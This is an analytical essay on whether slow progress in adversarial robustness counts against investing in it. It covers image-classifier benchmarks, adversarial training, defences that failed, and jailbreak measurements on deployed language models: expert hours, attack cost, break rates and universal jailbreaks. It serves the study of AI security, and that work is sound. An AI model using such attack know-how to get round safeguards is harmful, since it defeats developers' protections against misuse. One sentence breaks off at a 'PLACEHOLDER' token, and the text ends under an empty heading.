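# Does stalled progress on adversarial robustness count against investing in it?

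## The argument from stalled progress and the terms it uses

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working correctly when someone chooses or alters its inputs to make it fail. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described them in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since written thousands of papers on the problem without solving it. Some people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) conclude from this that plans for safe AI should not count on robust models, and that most new effort should go elsewhere.

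The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The change is too slight for a person to see, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", according to the picture's caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

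With language models, the usual worry is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, also reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards,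 meaning the refusal training, filters and account monitoring that a developer puts around a deployed model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that the government lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later and that access began to return on 1 July.

Anthropic distinguished this jailbreak from a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal one. The company also said it suspects perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible.

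### Threat models and the measurement of robustness

Altering the panda image and jailbreaking a chatbot are different tasks, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the panda case, the attacker wants the network to mislabel the image, knows everything about the network, and can change each pixel only slightly. Someone attacking a commercial language model typically wants specific help that the model is meant to refuse, sees only the model's replies, and can type anything.

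Most academic work uses threat models of the panda kind, because they are easy to state exactly. The attacker adds a change δ to an input x, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε, the perturbation bound. A common bound for small colour photographs is 8/255. Image files usually record the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of these numbers by at most 8. This kind of limit, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, applies to the largest single change and is called an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the overall length of the change, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to others. Researchers pick ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

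A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. The best model on one widely used ranking in early 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% at the 8/255 bound. The model therefore labeled roughly a quarter of the test images correctly when they were unaltered but incorrectly when they were attacked.

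Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because an image counts as safe when every attack tried on it has failed, and a better attack might succeed. Computing the true figure is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Mathematical certificates can provide a lower limit, but it is often far below the true figure. Many defences have looked strong only because evaluators tested them with unsuitable attacks. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

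### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted best. Developers generate attacked inputs during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version using an attack that computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. The effects of these changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. On a test with handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4% under this attack, compared with 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits.

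Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It depends on the model's adjustable parameters θ, the input x + δ and the correct label y. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ in the permitted set S that makes the loss largest. 𝔼 is the average of that worst-case loss over the data 𝒟. The outer "min" represents the developer, who sets θ to make this average as small as possible. Without the inner "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

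In practice, a computer alternates between the two problems. It attacks each training image using projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the bound. Then it updates the model on the attacked images with their correct labels, and attacks the updated model again. If the loss were small for every change in S, no permitted attack could succeed. The formula doesn't guarantee this for changes outside S, and the stepwise attack only approximates the inner maximum.

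Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy under their strongest attacks of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found these results promising and wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the defences that followed failed on re-examination. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described one from a paper at a leading computer security conference. Following the direction that should have increased the model's loss had made the model more accurate, and the paper offered an explanation. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy under attack was then 5%, compared with about 92% on clean inputs. The error troubled Carlini because researchers know more about testing image classifiers than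 any other part of the field, after almost 10,000 papers.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such mistakes less likely. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes and use different measures of error. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, which helps when a defence makes the model's gradients misleading. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for nearly all of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

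RobustBench is a public ranking built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set fixed bounds for each dataset on how much an attack could change an input, reran the evaluations themselves and invited outsiders to submit stronger adaptive attacks. They excluded some defences that standard attacks cannot test properly, such as models that behave randomly. The ranking covers more than 120 models and, according to its website, aims to track "real progress", so it is the natural place to look for a stall. However, it measures a narrow property, resistance to small bounded changes, which Croce and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

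### Gleave and McLean's statement of the argument

The fullest version of the argument from stalled progress comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), Gleave and McLean wrote that their best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every current system that solves a non-trivial task. They cited image classifiers, which remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of work, and language models that failed even after substantial adversarial training. They also cited FAR.AI's research on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. An opponent trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses beat it in 97% of games.

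Gleave and McLean are mainly concerned with helper models, which developers use to train, judge or check another model. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and then trains a main model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If some bad answers happen to get high predicted ratings, training tends to push the main model towards them. The main model then learns to produce adversarial examples for the reward model, even if nobody intended it. They write that the adversary may be only "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the standard procedure for training neural networks. They judge that many alignment methods run a high risk of this kind, and rate five families of them in a table.

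Gleave and McLean see two options. Researchers can make models more robust, or they can develop fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even when the models they use can be exploited. Gleave and McLean compare these options using two ideas common among people who set research priorities. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance, and tractability is how much progress additional effort can be expected to produce. They rate adversarial robustness low on neglectedness, because machine-learning researchers already give it much attention, and "low to medium" on tractability, because that attention has produced only modest progress. They favour fault-tolerant alignment, which they call highly neglected and plausibly tractable, but add that it needs more work before anyone can be sure of it.

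Their standard for success is lower than perfect robust accuracy. They would count robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still cheat those systems out of a limited amount of money or divert them for a while. They thought there was only a 20% chance of meeting even this standard before AI transforms the economy.

In their essay, Gleave and McLean say they hope robustness research continues, list better training methods among three promising directions, and ask people entering a crowded field to be selective about their projects. In a footnote, they allow that some areas may be both important for catastrophic risk and neglected, such as attacks with no limit on how far the input may change. Replying to a reader of the forum version, Gleave wrote more bluntly that he "largely" thinks solving robustness is intractable.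 He thought it was still worth trying to improve robustness at the margin, but was most excited by efforts to make systems that do not need it.

The rating and the comment are compatible if "solve" and "improve" mean different things. Additional work on a problem may make attacks rarer or harder to carry out even if a full solution is out of reach. Tractability, as defined above, concerns that additional work, so someone who doubts that anyone will solve robustness has not yet shown that it is a poor investment.

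### Four premises and two conclusions

The argument in its strong form, which goes somewhat further than Gleave and McLean do, has four premises:

1. Robustness has barely improved despite heavy effort.
2. Such a record predicts low returns to further effort.
3. What stalled is the kind of robustness that alignment needs.
4. Alignment can be achieved without it.

The effort in premise 1 is easy to document, but the lack of improvement is harder. Gleave and McLean themselves grant that defences have made attacks more difficult, so that attackers need cleverer methods or larger changes to the input. They are struck by the contrast with ordinary software, where most attackers can no longer find a serious flaw in a major operating system. Whether robustness has improved also depends a good deal on whether one measures it by benchmark scores, the cost of an attack, or the number of systems that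 nobody can break. FAR.AI's more recent work uses the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading language models reliably, and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Two of the four, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack in the test. This kind of evidence did not exist when Gleave and McLean wrote.

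Premise 2 is a claim about the future based on the past, so it needs a reason to think that the next years of work will resemble the last ones. Croce and Hein blamed part of the slow progress on poor testing, which left researchers unable to tell good ideas from bad. If they were right, the early papers are a weak guide to what the same effort would achieve once reliable tests exist.

The link between image benchmarks and alignment is the business of premise 3. Gleave and McleanPLACEHOLDER

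## Whether robustness has stalled on image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is the cleanest test of premise 1, that robustness has barely improved despite heavy effort. Researchers have attacked its 10,000 test images at the same 8/255 bound since 2017, and testing old and new models with AutoAttack makes their scores comparable. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 46% in their own tests and 44% under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) traces the rise from 44% to about 71% for a network by Peng and colleagues in 2023.

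In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% with a network described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues then modified that network and reached 75.28% in *MeanSparse*, also in 2024. The table below adds two strong models that RobustBench distributes from the years in between, one by Carmon and colleagues and one by Rebuffi and colleagues.

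| Year | Model | Robust accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44% | |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 15.5 points |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 7.0 points |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 4.5 points |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 2.6 points |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | 1.6 points |

Progress slowed after 2019 but did not stop. The two gains in 2024 together roughly equaled the field's progress over the previous two years.

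### What produced the gains

Synthetic training data appears to make the largest contribution. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network under adversarial training easily fits them too closely and does worse on new ones. Researchers therefore train an image generator on CIFAR-10 and use it to make millions of extra labelled images.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect by training one network design on different mixtures of real and generated images. The network correctly labelled 56.9% of attacked test images when trained only on real images, and 73.8% when trained on nine generated images for every real one. These figures are slightly high because the comparison used an attack that needs less computation than AutoAttack. The quality of the generated images matters as well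 as their number. Wu and colleagues list two earlier networks of the same design and size, trained for the same number of passes. One reached 66.11% with 100 million generated images, while the other reached 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator.

Larger networks and longer training also helped. When Wu and colleagues moved from a network with 85 million parameters to one with 302 million, robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the larger network five times as long raised its robust accuracy to 74.97%.

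A further gain came from changing the loss. Many of the leading models use a version called TRADES, which replaces the worst-case loss in Mądry's formula with two terms:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} K(\theta, x, x+\delta)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second term, K measures how much the model's output on the attacked image differs from its output on the original. The developer chooses β to set how much stability under attack counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

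Debenedetti and colleagues tried to rank these ingredients. They trained 320 networks with different settings, then fitted a statistical model that predicts robust accuracy from the settings alone. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. The loss mattered most for networks trained without synthetic data, and the number of parameters mattered more for networks trained with it.

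The final row of the table differs from the others because Amini and colleagues modified a network that others had already trained. They calculated the average of each internal signal over the training images. Whenever a signal comes close to its average, their method replaces it with the average. They argue that these small variations carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them. The change lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points.

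It also flattens the network's response to small changes, which makes the result harder to trust. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and a flat response leaves them nothing to follow, a problem called gradient masking. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, but they report that the gain persists under attacks that do not use gradients and that an adaptive attack removes only a small part of it. Even so, 73.71% is the safer figure to cite as the record.

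AutoAttack does not fully protect against this problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes groups of gradient-masking networks that, combined with some randomness, would score close to the AutoAttack record, but their accuracy under adaptive attacks was virtually zero. RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly, so it would not rank these.

### The cost in clean accuracy

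A model could gain robust accuracy by losing clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for the 98 models, dated 2018 to 2024, that RobustBench ranks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49%, which is 12.01 points below the 99.50% reached by the best ordinary classifier, trained without attacks.

Part of that gap exists because robustness researchers often use older network designs. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, which reduced the average gap to 7.59 points. For more than half of the models, Bunzel used a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same one. The average gap for the exact matches alone is 7.92 points, so using similar designs does not seem to distort the result much.

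The ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on unattacked images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Their average error rate is 6.35%, compared with 0.5% for that classifier, so they make about thirteen times as many mistakes on these images.

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust models from 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 84.56%, and those from 2024 had a mean of 91.42%. The newer models are also more robust, so researchers did not raise the record by giving up clean accuracy. Results look worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of only 44.78%, and the robust models' average clean accuracy is 29.47 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

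### Why the ranking ends in 2024

Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. This could mean that progress has stalled, or that nobody is updating the ranking.

RobustBench shows signs of reduced upkeep. In late August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, listed the last change to its code as 31 March. The newest version in PyPI's *recent updates for robustbench* (2025), a feed from the main public repository of Python software, dates from 11 April 2025.

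Results missing from Bunzel's set of 98 models are better evidence. The 2025 model by Wu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, which is 3.74 points below the best ordinary classifier. The smallest such gap in Bunzel's set is 4.27 points, so Wu's model cannot be in it. Its robust accuracy of 74.97% would have placed it second in that set.

A bigger omission concerns ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where the usual bound is 4/255. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% under AutoAttack. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a weak one-step attack, then finished briefly with full-size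 images and stronger attacks. Although trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, the network also beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 points against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

The lack of new entries in the ranking after 2024 is therefore weak evidence of a stall. On ImageNet, the ranking doesn't include a later gain of almost nine points. It is unclear whether progress on CIFAR-10 has stalled, since the one later result described here fell just short of the record.

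### What more computing power can buy

Two studies tried to predict how far existing methods could go with more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues sorted their 320 networks by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, took the most robust network at each level, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

The exponent is only 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise a model from 70% to about 71.6%. Going from 70% to 80% would take roughly 600,000 times the computation. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to the number of operations.

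This curve is probably too pessimistic about the field. The best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%, well below the 71% record at the time. Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but they got 59.92% and could not find the reason. They also used just one million synthetic images, and they found that added computation helped more when there was extra data. Wu's results allow a rough check. Five times the training raised the larger network from 72.17% to 74.97%, while the curve implies a rise to only about 73.3%.

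Bartoldson and colleagues used far more synthetic data and a formula that allows for a ceiling. In its simplest form, it is:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the full version, B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

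Even with perfect generated images, the fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their own record model needed a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate assumes the formula holds at almost a billion times more compute than they used to train any model. The exact number is very uncertain, but the conclusion that scale alone is impractical doesn't depend on it.

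Both formulas describe how robustness improves with more computation when the method stays fixed, but methods have changed. Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to choose a better balance between network size and data. With the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder, they trained a network less than a third as large that scored about one point higher. They conclude that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

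### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling of 90% leaves open what is wrong with the last tenth of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people also rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then labelled the original versions.

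People were also less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, by 25% on average, and some attacked images clearly looked like the wrong animal. Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling the formula had separately predicted.

People sometimes misread a hard but usable image, so Bartoldson and colleagues used a looser test. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images, about 7% of the full set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. So between 7% and 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, depending on how one counts.

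The 8/255 bound was supposed to stop attacks from changing what a picture seems to show. It mostly does for weak models, which an attacker can fool with meaningless noise. But fooling a robust model often requires such a change, and the benchmark then counts the model as wrong for giving an answer that many people would also give. Excluding these invalid images raises one model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

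The study is small, and its human subjects were the researchers. It also covers attacks on only one model, and attacks on a different model would produce a different set of invalid images. But it is clear enough that the official scores understate how close the best models are to human performance on this task.

### Published defences that failed

Nearly all the progress in the table comes from adversarial training. Other kinds of defence have a much worse record, and several groups have counted the failures.

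In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one year of a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the two defences that held up was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

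*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists several causes of gradient masking. A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, add randomness, or make gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Attackers have found ways around each of these. For example, they can replace the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or average the gradient over many random runs. These defences had stopped a standard attack from finding the adversarial examples but had not removed them.

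Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their papers, but this didn't help much at first. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, even though the original papers had tried to test them adaptively. Some of these defences still looked strong under AutoAttack, but their accuracy fell to almost zero under an attack designed for them. The defence that Carlini broke by changing one character is another example.

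Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses for their teaching value, so the fact that all thirteen failed doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. Croce and Hein retested a broader sample of published models, and most of the scores fell by less than 10%. The score of Mądry's network has fallen only two points since 2017.

These failures do not undermine the rising record, because the models behind it were tested with AutoAttack and mostly use a defence that has survived years of adaptive attacks. But the failures change what "heavy effort" means in premise 1. Many of the thousands of papers on robustness proposed defences that added nothing to the record, so much less effort went into the actual gains than the number of papers suggests.

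### In which senses robustness has stalled

Premise 1 is false if it refers to benchmark scores up to 2024. The rise from 44% to 75.28% covers 56% of the distance to a perfect score, or 68% of the distance to 90% if that is the highest score a model could reasonably achieve. Leaving out the doubtful gain from MeanSparse lowers these figures only to 53% and 65%.

The premise is closer to the truth as a claim about returns on computing power. Both scaling studies found that larger training runs add little robustness on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result from Wang and colleagues is a partial exception, because they gained 11 points over the previous best by greatly enlarging the network and the dataset. But they started from a much smaller scale relative to the difficulty of the task, so the same slowdown may lie ahead.

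The claim that robustness has stalled is closest to the truth for security. Robust accuracy is an average over images, while an attacker may need only one success. If an attacker can try ten images chosen at random from the test set, the chance that at least one produces a wrong label is more than 99.9% against the 2017 network and still 95% against the 73.71% model. Leaving out the invalid images lowers the second figure only to 90%. A model would need a robust accuracy of about 99% to bring the chance down to 10%. A developer who needs a classifier to withstand repeated attempts is therefore barely better off than in 2017, although robust accuracy has risen by about 30 points.

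## Whether robustness has stalled in deployed language models

The important measure of a deployed language model's robustness is how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to find one method that works. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains direct measurements of this. The Institute spent two years attacking leading models in partnership with their developers and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

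### Expert time needed for a universal jailbreak

One comparison from the same tests shows that attacks seeking help with biological misuse became much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak against one leading model. Attacking another, released six months later, required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

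In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies (2025) called the change real progress but said hours of work were a "pretty rough metric". Two models are also weak evidence of a trend. The Institute did not name them, and part of the difference may come from who built them. Davies said that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. But the attackers had been improving too, so an attacker whose skills stayed the same would presumably have seen the time needed rise more than 40-fold.

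How well a model resists attack depends as much on the kind of request as on the model. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm, because developers had concentrated their defences on a few dangerous subjects. This is one reason a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users post harmful answers from the same model online.

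More capable models are not much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the 40-fold rise to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. If that is right, effort produced a large return, whereas premise 2 of the argument from stalled progress implies that the return should be low.

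A later result from the Institute is less encouraging. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's 2026 model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked.

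Six hours is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier test, so this result is no evidence that the time an expert needs kept rising. But it suggests that strong defences have spread beyond biology, since Davies's team had needed only about 10 minutes for most other subjects. Both inferences are tentative because the tests involved different models and kinds of harm.

### Comparisons of leading models in 2026

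The Institute mostly doesn't name the models in its published figures. FAR.AI names the models on its leaderboard and runs the same attacks on each. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester choose another 500.

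The researchers first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the area's full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. The table shows the results for the newest model from each of four companies in July 2026.

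| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one area. The true counts for the two weaker models are probably higher still. People checked a sample of 600 responses and found that the automated graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the failures as successes.

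The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, not the price of a known attack. The researchers found no universal jailbreak in their sample, and from that they calculated how much more searching of the same kind an attacker would probably have to do, if a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations at all.

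Timm and colleagues also tested only fixed attacks, prepared in advance. They left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies because these cost too much to run at that scale, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. GPT-5.5 withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's test, although the Institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI's updates may have blocked that jailbreak before the test, or the fixed attacks may have been too weak to expose the vulnerability.

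Newer models are not always safer. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI regards this kind of weakness as a choice by the developer. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every successful attack belonged to a known class that other companies already defend against, and the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of steady work.

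The leaderboard counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Refusing harmless requests is the language-model version of losing clean accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December meant to correct for this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals, and one of its five component tests checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques.

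Davies's team found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about 15 times easier to compromise than models that a company hosts. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. It refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three jailbreaks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work, and succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area they tested. The quickest was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for the leaderboard.

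A model's refusal of direct requests is almost no evidence that it resists attack, much as clean accuracy is little evidence of robust accuracy. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

The best-known hosted products also failed in 2026. In the spring, the US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got a feasible plan for a serious attack from each of the four in under 12 hours. These tests came before the release of Claude Fable 5. Getting a plan for one attack is also easier than finding a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, though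 one plan may be all that an attacker wants.

### Break rates and repeated attempts

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical and biological weapons succeeds on each of 54 models. The next table gives its rates for three models from November 2026 and the number of attempts that would give an attacker at least an even chance of one success if attempts were independent.

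| Model | Chemical: break rate | Attempts for an even chance | Biological: break rate | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

The calculation is the same as the one for repeated attacks on an image classifier. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

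$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 1.4%. If attempts are independent, the chance that 50 all fail is 0.986^50, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. A break rate that looks low on a ranking would therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

It is not right, and it can err in either direction. Attackers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may be more likely to succeed than an earlier one. Once they have a universal jailbreak, almost every further request succeeds. But attackers also differ in skill, and someone who keeps trying variations of a bad idea may never succeed.

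Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that people differ widely in their skill at breaking models. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. If every participant had that success rate, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of breaking a model at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about one in four, broke a model. Many of the others may have given up early, but the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, so skill probably explains a good part of the difference.

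Such differences change the earlier example considerably. Suppose that only one attacker in four can break GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt. The capable attackers must then succeed on 5.6% of their attempts, so each has a 94% chance of a break within 50 attempts, while the rest have none. For an attacker picked at random, the chance is about 24%, less than half of what independence implied. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about large numbers of unskilled people, but a developer worried about a few experts has more reason for concern than the average rate suggests.

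Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, classes monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards, separate from anything done to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of a ban. An attacker with one account and a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would then have about a 12% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With six accounts, the chance would be above 50%. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account and whether monitoring detects failed attempts. Bans offer no protection when attackers run the model on their own computers.

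Contest averages are a poor guide to progress over time. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a spring 2025 contest with the Institute. That rate of 3.4% is not much higher than the 2.8% of November 2026. But the earlier contest asked participants to make AI agents carry out harmful actions, the models were different, and contestants in the later one had another year and a half to practise. The spread between models is more informative. In the November contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an almost 40-fold difference.

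### Published defences under adaptive attack

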